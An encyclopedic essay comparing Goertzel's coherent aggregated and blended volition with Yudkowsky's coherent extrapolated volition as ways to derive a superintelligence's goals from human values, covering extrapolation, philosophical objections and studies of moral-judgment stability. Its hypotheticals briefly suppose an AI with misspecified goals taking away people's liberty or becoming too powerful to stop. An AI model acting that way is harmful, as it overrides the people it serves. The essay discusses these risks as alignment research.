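# Coherent Aggregated Volition and Coherent Blended Volition: Deriving an AI's Goals from What People Value Now

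## The original proposal and the two alternatives to it

Coherent aggregated volition (CAV) and coherent blended volition (CBV) are two proposals for deriving the goals of a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) from what people value now. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published the first in 2010, and he and Joel Pitt published the second in 2012. Both respond to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. "Volition" means what a person wants, and much of the disagreement is about which wants should count as volition.

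### Why not write the goals down?

Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the blog post that introduced CAV, divides the making of a beneficial AI into three problems. The first is to build a machine that pursues its goals rationally, given what it knows. The second is to structure its goal system so that it keeps the spirit of those goals when it meets strange circumstances or rewrites its own code. The third is to supply goals that would benefit people if the machine kept them and pursued them competently, which Goertzel calls goal content. CEV, CAV and CBV deal only with goal content, so they don't prevent a machine from drifting away from the goals it was given. But a machine that doesn't drift will keep bad goals too. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a self-improving AI might become too powerful for anyone to stop, and that any difference between its goals and ours could then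 be disastrous.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that the obvious approach, writing down good principles for an AI to follow, fails in several ways. A moral principle works on a human listener because the listener shares the speaker's emotional makeup and fills in what the principle leaves out. A machine has no such makeup, and one that learns to make humans smile may end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

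Suppose the principles did get across. Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture human values as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much we value them, with a separate term for each of our drives:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The number 245 is only for illustration, and he grants that human psychology doesn't really run on utility functions. Ten commandments would give the AI ten terms, V₁ to V₁₀, each a rough and partly wrong copy of the matching U. Worse, U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ would be missing, so the AI would violate those values without detecting it. For example, it might take away everybody's liberty to keep them from harm.

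The principles may also be wrong. Yudkowsky points out that black Americans rode in the back of the bus within living memory, and wonders which of our ordinary practices will look like that later. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry in which he later restated the idea, uses the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had built a superintelligence and programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and everyone after them would have had to live under those values.

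AI programmers are, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. So he would have them base the AI's goals on what humanity wants. They would write a procedure for finding that out, and the AI would take its goals from the result. He admits that the programmers would still be making the decision to defer to humanity and choosing the procedure. The three proposals differ in the procedure they use.

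### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky introduces his procedure with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, though Yudkowsky says there is also a sense in which Fred wants B, and he uses "volition" for that sense. If Fred were told where the diamond was, he would predictably choose B. A friend who knew this and still gave him box A because he asked for it would not be helping him.

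To reach this verdict, the friend has to extrapolate by imagining a second Fred who knows what the boxes contain and going by that Fred's choice. The second Fred is so close to the first that hardly anyone notices the step. Yudkowsky then makes the same Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what *he* would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. A Fred able to answer would need years of education and would have to face moral questions that the present Fred doesn't know how to ask. Different possible versions of Fred would give different code, and the present Fred might not recognize any of those versions. Few people will object to the extrapolation about the boxes. The objections to CEV are about how far extrapolation can go toward the second case before the result is no longer what Fred wants.

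CEV applies this to all of humankind. The AI would work out what people would want if they were improved in four ways, and act where those wants agree.

The first condition is that we "knew more". In the diamond case, this means removing the person's false belief and seeing what they would choose. This isn't always so simple. Fred might refuse even to consider that box A is empty, or to discuss what should happen if it is, and still be indignant when he opens it.

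The next condition is that we "thought faster". For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week to think, they would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this clause to cover thinking *better* as well, even with a brain that has more neurons, which is a much bigger change than an extra week of thought.

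The third condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". People have parts of themselves they would change if they could, and Yudkowsky does not want an AI to serve desires that the people who have them would disown (his example is a wish to murder). Arbital gives a milder example. A man campaigns to outlaw green shoes, sincerely believing he is acting out of goodness. If he could read a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and he would drop the campaign.

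The last condition is that we "had grown up farther together". People form their views in company, so the AI should not extrapolate each person as though they had done this growing up alone. Yudkowsky wants the model to include the social forces that make people nicer. It may leave out forces that people would judge not worth following, such as trash-talk television.

"Coherent" refers to how the AI then handles agreement and disagreement among the extrapolated people. They might nearly all agree that they don't want a runaway machine to turn them into paperclips, but never agree about pizza toppings. According to Arbital, the AI should then prevent the paperclip outcome and take no action on toppings. The strength and clarity of a preference also matter, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity can lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

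The definition is also self-referential. People's own wishes determine which of their desires count, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people turn out to want that. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what solution humanity wants, which might be no AI of this kind at all. He was not very attached to CEV, at least on paper, and told his readers that he might scrap it in 2005.

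He also names three quantities for judging an extrapolation, which he describes as ad hoc:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nothing the AI can compute will narrow it down, your volition about the banana is spread. Extrapolating the wish to be a better person can widen spread or reduce it. You may be torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City, while a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia.
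- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, and would complain if you didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now, and how firm the steps were that led to it. At short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At long distance you would find the wish blankly incomprehensible. Your actual decision is "ground zero".

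When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

### Goertzel's two replies

Goertzel has known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s. In his October 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he recalls Yudkowsky visiting his company in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the breadth of human intelligence), or at least to think hard about its safety. Goertzel was later head of research for a time at Yudkowsky's organization, the Singularity Institute, which had published the CEV paper. The two tried to reconcile their views there and mostly failed, but they remained on friendly terms.

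Goertzel wrote the blog post of 12 March 2010 in response to Roko Mijic, another writer on superintelligence, who had listed five properties that a superintelligence ought to have. Mijic had presented CEV as one of many designs that would have these properties. Goertzel thought this framework was clearer than Yudkowsky's, and he discussed each property before proposing a design himself.

| Mijic's property | What it asks for | Goertzel's verdict | Where CAV stands |
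|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-algorithm | The AI gathers most of its goals from human minds while it runs, instead of having them from its programmers beforehand | A good requirement | Follows it |
| Factually correct beliefs | The AI finds the true answer to factual questions and corrects preferences that rest on false ones | Problematic if it is too strict | Follows it by degrees, according to the evidence |
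| Singleton | There is one superintelligence, and it controls everything within reach | Nobody can know yet whether this is best, and nobody has to decide now | Suits one AI or many |
| Reflection | Individuals or groups think their preferences over and revise them | A good requirement | Does not explicitly include it |
| Preference aggregation | The AI combines the preferences of a whole group | A good requirement | Follows it |

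Goertzel doubts factual correction because some people have built their goals and other beliefs around something false, and it is hard to tell how they would react to the truth. Their reactions would depend on those of the people around them, and *Coherent Aggregated Volition* suggests that even a superintelligence may find such a chaotic system difficult to predict. Goertzel settles for a bias toward correct beliefs that does not always override people's preferences. The diamond example leaves out the problem of predicting reactions, because nothing else in Fred's life depends on which box he picked.

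Goertzel calls reflection a good requirement but, oddly, leaves it out of CAV. He suggests counting only the goals and beliefs that people show in a reflective frame of mind, to exclude those that come from rage or mania, but he concedes that this falls far short of the deep reflection in CEV. Yudkowsky's third clause depends mostly on reflection, so CAV is missing more of CEV than a reader might expect from its similar name.

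CAV starts from what Goertzel calls a "gobs", short for goal and belief set. He keeps goals and beliefs together because most goals make sense only given certain beliefs. An optimization program then searches for a single set that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and close to the sets that people already hold. "Volition" here has its everyday meaning, roughly what a person chooses, so nobody has to predict what a wiser person would choose. Fred need not be stuck with box A, because his goal of getting a diamond can stay in the set while his belief about where it is drops out for lack of evidence. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, illustrate the difference from CEV with the example of Bob Jones, who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to nonviolence. CEV would discard the longing because of Bob's aspiration,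 while CAV would discard it because few other people share it and it fits badly with the rest of what humanity values. Goertzel claimed in 2010 that programmers could already build a toy version, but *A review of proposals toward safe AI*, an outside summary, calls the full-scale computation "still quite intractable".

CBV appears in the 2012 paper, among nine suggestions for making a friendly AI more likely. In CBV, people do the work that CAV gave to an optimization program. They explore possible futures together in long, structured discussions and combine the essentials of each view into a new, shared set of values. The people whose views went into the blend must agree, to some extent, that it keeps enough of what was essential to them. Goertzel and Pitt expect such discussions to involve many of the same kinds of extrapolation as CEV, but people would do the extrapolating themselves,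 with help from internet tools, instead of leaving it to highly specialized software.

According to the 2012 paper, the name changed because readers took "aggregated" to mean "averaged", which Goertzel had not intended. The misreading is understandable, because CAV maximizes, among other things, the *average* similarity between the chosen set and everybody's own. But a set can be close to many views on average without being an average of them. The paper treats CBV as a better way to think about the core idea of CAV. This understates the change, because CBV replaces a search by computer with a negotiation among people and adds a condition about consent that the 2010 version lacked.

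### No guarantees, and what the authors have said since

Goertzel offered neither proposal as a guarantee of safety. He says in the 2010 post that CAV does not give a provably beneficial AI, and that CEV might not either, even if someone made it precise. He added this after a reader complained that CAV was almost surely not provable. Goertzel and Pitt go further and say they don't think anyone can guarantee friendliness. A proof would need large advances in mathematics, a formal definition of what is good for people, and probably a formal model of the world in which the AI acts. They aim only to improve the odds. Goertzel has kept to this view and titled a May 2024 essay *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*.

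Yudkowsky has kept CEV as an ideal but has become less and less willing to recommend that people build it. Arbital presents CEV as a goal for a superintelligence only if you are extremely confident that you can align the system on a very complicated target. On this view, the first AI should carry out some limited task, and CEV might be what a project's members agree on for the second. In a note added in 2023, he accepts the objection that one scheme for combining people's wishes would let a small minority who want to harm others extort the whole future. He adds that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV anyway, even with a long time to deliberate. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no one would survive the building of a superintelligence. This is not a complete reversal, since in 2004 he was already comparing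 arguments over goal content to planning the victory party before the revolution.

Goertzel's emphasis has also changed. His reply to that book, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, does not mention CAV or CBV. It stresses the design of the AI's mind, who owns and controls it, and the uses that shape its early learning, and it compares creating an AI to raising children well. In a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said that he would explicitly put compassion and benefit to others among the AI's top-level goals and then bring the system up by doing useful work alongside it. This is closer to writing down a principle than anything he proposed in 2010, when he liked the idea of gathering most of an AI's goals from human minds. The two approaches are compatible, since an AI brought up among people would also pick up some of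 their values. He also objected to permanently fixing the "2026 values" of some slice of society in a powerful machine. That objection applies to CAV unless somebody keeps recomputing it, and the 2010 post did say that CAV would evolve along with humanity.

Goertzel objects first that CEV is speculative, because nobody has good grounds for thinking that a machine could predict what people would want if they were wiser, or that their wishes would then agree. He also objects that it is paternalistic, because an AI acting on those predictions would override people's actual choices and tell them it was doing what they really wanted. The objection to his approach is that an AI that takes people as they are also takes on their present confusions, and *Coherent Aggregated Volition* concedes that CAV will probably inherit more of what is bad in humanity than CEV would.

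## Deciding how far to extrapolate

An AI can take people's wishes as they are, or it can first work out what they would want if they were different. Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagree about how different these hypothetical people should be from the real ones. The table starts with Fred's actual decision and ends with the largest change that CEV includes.

| Step | What the AI goes by | Fred's case | What somebody has to predict |
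|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decision | What people choose | He asks for box A and gets it | Nothing |
| Factual correction | What they would choose without a false belief | He gets box B, where the diamond is | His choice once he knows where it is |
| Reflective frame of mind | What they say when calm and thoughtful | Nothing he says in a rage counts | Very little, since somebody can wait and ask him |
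| Disowned desires removed | What they would want without the desires they reject | His wish to kill a man he hates doesn't count | What he would want if the hatred faded |
| Years of growth together | What they would want after maturing in each other's company | He has a view on the code of a benevolent AI | How the whole of humanity would develop |

The smaller changes are fairly easy to check. Fred can open both boxes, and a man in a rage can speak for himself once he calms down. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, describes a similar case, in which someone wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky explained how an AI could correct such mistakes. It would build a model that predicts the person's decisions and separate the values in the model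 from the beliefs. Then it would replace those beliefs with its own, better ones and run the model again, and the model would predict that the person chooses water. Separating values from beliefs is easy in this case but much harder with people who have built their goals around something false.

Removing disowned desires takes much more prediction. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that Fred made up this justification because he hates Steve. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger even after Fred stops believing in celestial beings, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder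 out of Fred's volition. He rates this as a medium-distance extrapolation but suspects that we would call it short if people routinely edited their own minds, so distance depends partly on what people are used to.

CEV extrapolates as far as people growing together, though Yudkowsky sets a limit. He would extrapolate to a medium distance, partly to capture moral progress, and let the extrapolated people decide whether to go further. He could accept handing the world to a volition that nobody now understands, but he would want a reason for doing so that people can understand.

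CAV stops much earlier, though still beyond the actual decision. Its criteria include evidence for beliefs, which takes it part of the way to factual correction. But the search can trade evidence against closeness to what people already think, so a popular falsehood that supports many of their goals might survive. Adding Goertzel's variant for reflective frames of mind moves CAV up another step. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* he also recommends teaching people to reflect on their goals before anyone applies the method. That changes the people themselves, so nobody has to predict the result.

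CAV would presumably drop Fred's wish to kill Steve, as it would Bob Jones's longing to kill Martians, because hardly anyone shares it. It doesn't have to predict anything about Fred's character. But this works only for unusual desires, and many people disown desires that nearly everyone has.

CBV has no fixed place in the table because the participants in a discussion may only correct each other's facts, or they may talk for years and become different people. In the second case, they have grown up further together in real life, without a simulation.

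### Many possible Freds

Goertzel's charge of speculation applies mainly to the last two steps. Fred hates Steve but wants to be a person who hates nobody. Someone with such conflicts could develop in many directions, depending on what happens to him and on mental processes that may be chaotic, so there is no single "Fred that Fred would like to be" for the AI to consult. Goertzel adds that present-day Fred might not regard all, or even any, of these future Freds as himself.

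The AI might take an average, but there are many kinds of average. Suppose that Fred plans to marry Susie, and that ten future Freds are equally likely. Six are mildly glad about the marriage (+2 each), and four bitterly regret it (−5 each). A majority favors the wedding, but the mean score is −0.8, so the choice between a majority vote and a mean determines whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. The scores are also suspect, because one Fred's gladness and another's regret may not be on the same scale. This is the old problem of comparing well-being between people, and crazy88 and Muehlhauser note that it also arises within a single person.

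Better prediction doesn't always help. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who knows they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. An AI could predict both future selves perfectly, leaving no spread in Yudkowsky's terms, but there would still be muddle because each self would prefer the other's life.

The charge is stronger when more than one person is involved because, as Goertzel points out, people's reactions to a corrected belief depend on one another. If an AI corrects a belief that a whole village has built its way of life on, a few early reactions might sway the rest of the village one way or the other. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this. He says that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, and that individual volition is no easier.

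### End-points reached by chance

Goertzel had described a worse possibility five years before he proposed CAV. Goertzel (2005), in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, an email to the SL4 mailing list, starts from two hypotheses:

- Minds that become superhumanly intelligent tend to settle into one of N stable end-points, A₁ to A_N, where N is much smaller than the number of people.
- Which end-point a person reaches depends heavily on their environment, so the same person could end up in more than one.

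He doesn't claim that either is true, but he points out that nobody knows them to be false.

One way to get a single answer is to choose the end-point that most people reach, averaged over all plausible environments. Goertzel is not at all comfortable with this, and I think most readers of the hypotheses would feel the same once they saw what the average measures.

If everybody could reach every end-point, the winner would depend mostly on which environments the programmers counted as plausible. Suppose village life leads people to A₁ and city life leads them to A₂. The programmers could then change the winner by including more cities, even though the people would be the same.

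Yudkowsky had considered appointing a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or call it off. Goertzel imagines having this job and wanting a third option, which is to divide the universe into N parts and give each end-point a share of the resources:

share of Aᵢ ∝ probability that a random mind in a random environment ends up in Aᵢ

But perhaps none of the minds at the end-points would want a divided universe. Or perhaps only those at the judge's own end-point would, and that end-point might have a probability of 3.2%. He concludes that a yes-or-no check is too crude.

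Goertzel's remedy is to extrapolate repeatedly and have people study each result before the next round. The first extrapolator predicts the volition of humanity today. Everyone studies the prediction, and the second extrapolator starts from humanity as it is after that study, and so on. If the first extrapolator were perfect, all the later ones would agree with it. Real extrapolators would rely on approximations, so they would probably differ at first, and Goertzel suggests placing some trust in the result once a few successive rounds have substantially agreed.

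However, successive rounds might agree because the predictions themselves influence people. People who keep reading that their wiser selves would give up private property may give it up, and the next extrapolation will then match the last one. A different first prediction could also lead the series to a different end-point, so chance still plays a role. Goertzel liked that the scheme would let living people take part in deciding their own fate, which is also the main idea of CBV seven years later. But he thought that accurate extrapolators would be far harder to build than superhuman AI, and said that he was presenting the scheme mainly for stimulation and amusement.

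### When the prediction breaks down

Under the rules in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, CEV would act only on wishes common to nearly all the end-points, rather than simply choosing the most common end-point. If people's volitions depend on their environment, they are spread, and the AI should leave options open and wait for humanity to decide. This avoids an arbitrary choice of end-point, but it may leave the AI with very little to do.

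Yudkowsky also asks for more agreement before the AI makes something happen than before it prevents something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but he thinks it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The narrower a future is, the more agreement the AI needs to steer humanity into it, and the less it needs to rule it out.

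This makes speculation less dangerous, since the most speculative wishes can do little except block things. But Yudkowsky weakened the rule in the same paper. He worried that requiring broad agreement would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first procedure with a better one, so he reclassified the rules about agreement as features of a pleasant future society, which might or might not belong in the initial procedure. A defender of CEV who relies on these rules also has to answer his worry.

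His remaining reply is that CEV should fail visibly. If the AI finds it can't predict human moral judgments, the attempt should end early and harmlessly. Arbital adds that if people's extrapolated wishes agree on nothing, the programmers probably chose a silly definition and should rethink it. It also warns against making a dozen such attempts, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

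That warning applies to the whole idea of failing visibly. An AI can notice when its predictions scatter, but it has a much harder time noticing that they are all wrong in the same direction, because a biased model can make confident predictions with little spread. Measuring spread therefore offers people less protection from a mistaken theory of how people mature than from chaos.

The AI can also extrapolate less. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depends on how someone explains the circle to them, the AI should fall back on something simpler, such as which topping they would pick if offered all three. Yudkowsky and Goertzel nearly agree here, since both would rather use a person's present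 choice than an unstable prediction.

### Whether a fully informed person is one judge

Predicting what Fred would become is hard, and some philosophers also doubt that a fully informed Fred could give a verdict at all. They are criticizing theories on which something is good for you if an ideal version of you, fully informed and rational, would advise you to want it. These theories use what your ideal self would advise, not what it would want for itself, because its needs differ from yours. For example, you may want to look up when a film starts, but your ideal self already knows.

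Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. To compare all the lives you might lead, the advisor has to know what each would be like, and it can only know some experiences by having them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of first kisses. An advisor who has sampled many of them can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone would.

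The advisor might lose its memory after each life and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the advisor may judge that life by standards foreign to the life itself. The process might also drive the advisor insane. Even a sane advisor might be so used to perfection that it thinks the ordinary person would be better off dead. People's outlooks also change, so you would have a different advisor for each moment of your life, and the advisors might disagree.

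In a review, Norlin (1995) describes two related objections that Connie Rosati raised the same year. The first concerns a woman who bluntly tells her friends their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, but the woman has none, so she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants. The second concerns a choice between a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

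Norlin thinks Rosati shows that imagining such an advisor leads to vexing problems, but not that such an advisor is impossible. He also points out that her arguments are about *full* information, so they may not apply to an advisor who knows only what the woman is capable of knowing. Rosati also argues that full-information theories identify people with their current motives and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those motives include a person's ideals. CEV does something similar with Fred, whose hope to stop hating people is already part of him.

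The writer Gwern, who outlined Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, rejects the premise that the advisor must never make a mistake. He argues that no agent could meet that standard under any serious moral theory, so an argument that depends on it proves too much. This reply suits CEV well because, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 put it, CEV only has to find out what is good for people accurately enough to produce a decent future. Sobel's opponents wanted to define what is good for a person, and a definition has to be right in every case.

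One proposal is a parliament of selves. The AI would simulate versions of Fred who start from different times and develop along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. No version has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and voting deals with disagreements between them. But no member can compare all the lives, and if most paths lead to madness, a random selection would produce a mostly mad parliament. The proposal also doesn't answer the objection about being better off dead.

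Yudkowsky answered that objection in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. People feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so a perfect being who imagines becoming ordinary sees a terrible loss. Judging by gains and losses leads people into circular preferences, and the AI would have to convert these judgments into judgments about outcomes anyway. After that conversion, the perfect being would no longer see an ordinary life as a terrible loss.

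His answer about incompatible lives is that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count this as a reason to give him any. He wants it to consider how his *current* values judge the addict's experiences. This is sensible, but it means judging at least some future selves by present values, and CEV then needs a way to tell an addict from a person who has grown wiser. The philosophers' objections are strongest against the largest extrapolations and barely apply to a correction about bleach, so they give some support to Goertzel's choice to extrapolate less.

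### Situations nobody has met

They don't support abandoning extrapolation altogether. The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires *determine* what is good for us should want to improve those desires first. If your watch made it three o'clock by showing three o'clock, you would have no reason to replace the battery. Sobel, who still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible in 2009, answers that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't fully a desire for the thing as it is. He adds that we can benefit from things we don't desire, just as someone who has never tried pineapple may not want any but may love it once they taste it.

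A record of the present goals of someone who has never tasted pineapple would contain nothing about it. This gap hardly matters, because the person can try a slice. Such gaps matter more when a powerful AI could create situations nobody has experienced, and CAV has to cover those situations too.

People's present values extend to some questions they can't yet understand. Yudkowsky remarks that hunter-gatherer Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. This is surely right, but it is a prediction about how Fred would answer if he understood the question. The prediction is easy to make only because the outcome would destroy everything he cares about.

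Other cases are harder. Suppose an AI runs a copy of a person's mind on a computer and must decide whether it may delete the copy afterwards. Nearly everyone has the goal of not killing people, but few have a settled view on whether the copy is a person. A goal-and-belief set could satisfy all of CAV's criteria and still leave the question open. The AI might infer an answer from the rest of the set, but it would be predicting what people would say if they thought about it, which is extrapolation again.

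The AI could also explain the situation, ask people, and compute a new set. This fits Goertzel's intention that CAV should evolve along with humanity, and it is clearly better than guessing when there is time. But some decisions come before anyone can know what it is like to live with the result. People deciding whether to move their minds into computers might, like Bykvist's reluctant spouse, give one answer beforehand and the opposite one afterwards, so the AI would still need a rule for which answer counts.

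CBV handles part of this better because the participants discuss possible futures in advance, so they could consider the question of copied minds before anyone makes one. They would still be predicting their own reactions, and they can only discuss what somebody has thought of. When something new comes up, they can meet again, provided the AI waits for them.

Both of Goertzel's proposals remove a good deal of speculation, because nobody has to guess what sort of man Fred will become, choose among the possible Freds, or simulate a society as it matures. CAV still requires choosing a kind of average, and Goertzel admits that different choices would give different results, but the average is taken over people who exist and can object. Both proposals still require predictions about new cases. Most of these will involve less extrapolation than anything in the last row of the table, and people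 can often correct a wrong one when they see it.

CEV includes a measure of its own uncertainty and an instruction to stop when that gets too high, but CAV's criteria include neither. An AI that followed CAV might make a long guess about copied minds as readily as a short one about paperclips, unless somebody added a rule like Yudkowsky's. The guesses would also get longer as the world moved away from the one in which people had formed their views. CAV therefore avoids most of the speculation if the world changes slowly and somebody keeps recomputing the set of values. If a superintelligence rebuilt the world from a single snapshot of people's values, it would later have to do much of the extrapolating that Goertzel wanted to avoid, without CEV's safeguards.

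## Recording what people want and believe

Coherent aggregated volition needs an up-to-date record of what people want. Goertzel's unit for this record is the goal-and-belief set. Suppose Maria and Tom both want never to kill a person, but only Maria believes that a human embryo is a person. If the record listed this goal alone, they would appear to agree, even though Maria wants to close the local fertility clinic and Tom is a patient there. The record must also include their beliefs to show what each of them means by the goal.

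Fred's belief about the diamond was false, and he could correct it by opening a box. Maria and Tom can't find out by experiment what counts as a person, so CAV's preference for well-supported beliefs can't settle their disagreement.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, one person can hold several of these sets at once, each to some degree, and none of them has to be consistent. Suppose that on weekdays a landlord wants the highest rent he can get and believes that poor tenants are careless, but on Sundays he wants to help the poor and believes that they are unlucky. A recorder might give the weekday set a degree of 0.8 and the Sunday set 0.6. The degrees can add up to more than 1 because each measures how well one set fits him. Goertzel writes only that a person "may be interpreted" to hold sets in this way, so the degrees come from an observer, and another observer might choose different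 ones.

The format of the entries is less clear. For a toy version, Goertzel suggests simple software agents whose goals and beliefs are already formulas of propositional logic, which makes contradictions easy to find. People mostly express their goals and beliefs in ordinary sentences. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that natural language is usually the best way to give an AI its goals, because human values and words are both ambiguous. If he is right, translating Maria's sentence into logic loses part of what she meant, so a careful recorder would keep the original sentence next to the translation.

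### Ways of finding out

In 2010 Goertzel thought some variant of CAV might work for the whole human population, perhaps within a few decades, once scientists understood the brain well and could scan it without surgery. A scan could record the values of people who can't put them into words, and it would make lying harder. But somebody would still have to interpret the scan, and finding the brain activity that amounts to a belief about embryos looks much harder than asking people what they believe. Scanning everybody would also require either everybody's consent or a government willing to scan people without it.

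Tim Tyler, a reader of the post, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived long before the scanners did. Goertzel replied that an AI already disposed to please people might invent the scanner and then carry out CAV. Tyler answered that this assumes the problem is already solved. He was right, because CAV is supposed to supply the machine's goals and so can't depend on a machine that already has good ones. Goertzel agreed that getting the first machine right was the hard part, and said he had spent most of his research on it.

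Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt called brain imaging an interesting prospect and turned to "more prosaic methods", starting with direct questions. Questions are cheap, and people can explain their answers, but they may give the answer that sounds best or may never have thought about the matter before.

Goertzel and Pitt would also collect people's ethical reactions to real and invented situations. A specific case forces a choice that a general question lets people avoid, since nearly everyone is in favor of both fairness and saving lives. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They then estimated how much weight, β, each person gave to each feature F of the patients:

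ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)

Suppose someone gives each dependent child a weight of 0.5 and each year on the waiting list a weight of 0.2. If patient A has two more children and patient B has waited five years longer, the difference is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 and the model gives each patient a 50% chance of being chosen. If A has four more children and both have waited equally long, the difference is 2 and A's chance is 88%.

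This reduces many choices to a short statement of what someone cares about, but it covers only the features the researchers thought to include. Real cases have real stakes, which should make people take them more seriously, but nobody can produce them on demand, and different people rarely face the same one.

Goertzel and Pitt's example of online drafting is New Zealand, where in 2007 the police invited the public to help write a new Policing Act on a wiki before a draft went to parliament. A wiki can produce careful wording that many people have had a chance to correct. But it produces a single document, while CAV needs sets of goals and beliefs for each person. The final text also won't show what someone wanted if they lost an argument and stopped editing.

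Software can also measure the mood of public comments on social media, or sort them by the words people use. This picks up the views of people who would never fill in a questionnaire, and it is fast enough to follow the news. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge the suspicion that it doesn't reflect what a population really feels, though they expected it to improve along with AI. They also say that people online talk mostly to those who share their views and keep quiet when they fear an attack, which adds to the doubt. Measuring mood may also miss what people believe, since angry comments about a court ruling may not show what the commenters think the ruling was.

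Apart from scanning, these methods all favor what people readily show. In a 2015 essay, Goertzel predicts that an AI raised among people would mostly favor modern culture over older, tribal values, partly because modern values are more visible in people's behavior and so easier to detect. He doesn't seem troubled by this, and he admits that the resulting values would be close to his own. But favoring what is easy to detect biases a record of people's values, because a loyalty that someone would die for but never mentions could get less weight than an opinion they repeat every day.

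### Whether people give the same answer twice

A record of people's present values is of little use if those values soon change. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each sacrifice on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated it again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognize. Their ratings changed 49% of the time. They switched between "should" and "should not" 14% of the time (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma), and more than half of them did so at least once.

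Changing your mind for a good reason isn't a flaw, so the researchers brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to see whether good reasons explained the changes. People who had changed an answer before were more likely to change it again, which one wouldn't expect if they had reasoned their way to a new view. Only about a sixth of the changes in rating came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong grant that people's judgments may be steadier in real life than in an online survey.

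The kidney studies asked the same questions more often. Boerstler and colleagues ran up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time, compared with 1% or less on uncontroversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger of their two experiments never departed from their usual answers. The program asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so slips of the finger don't explain the changes. Nor does carelessness, since people took longer over the answers that broke their pattern. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found departure rates of 6–20%, with higher rates in cases where considerations conflicted.

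An interviewer who questions each person only twice will see the two answers differ more often than these rates suggest. A person who randomly departs from their usual answer one time in seven will answer differently in about a quarter of all pairs of sessions (2 × 1/7 × 6/7 ≈ 0.24).

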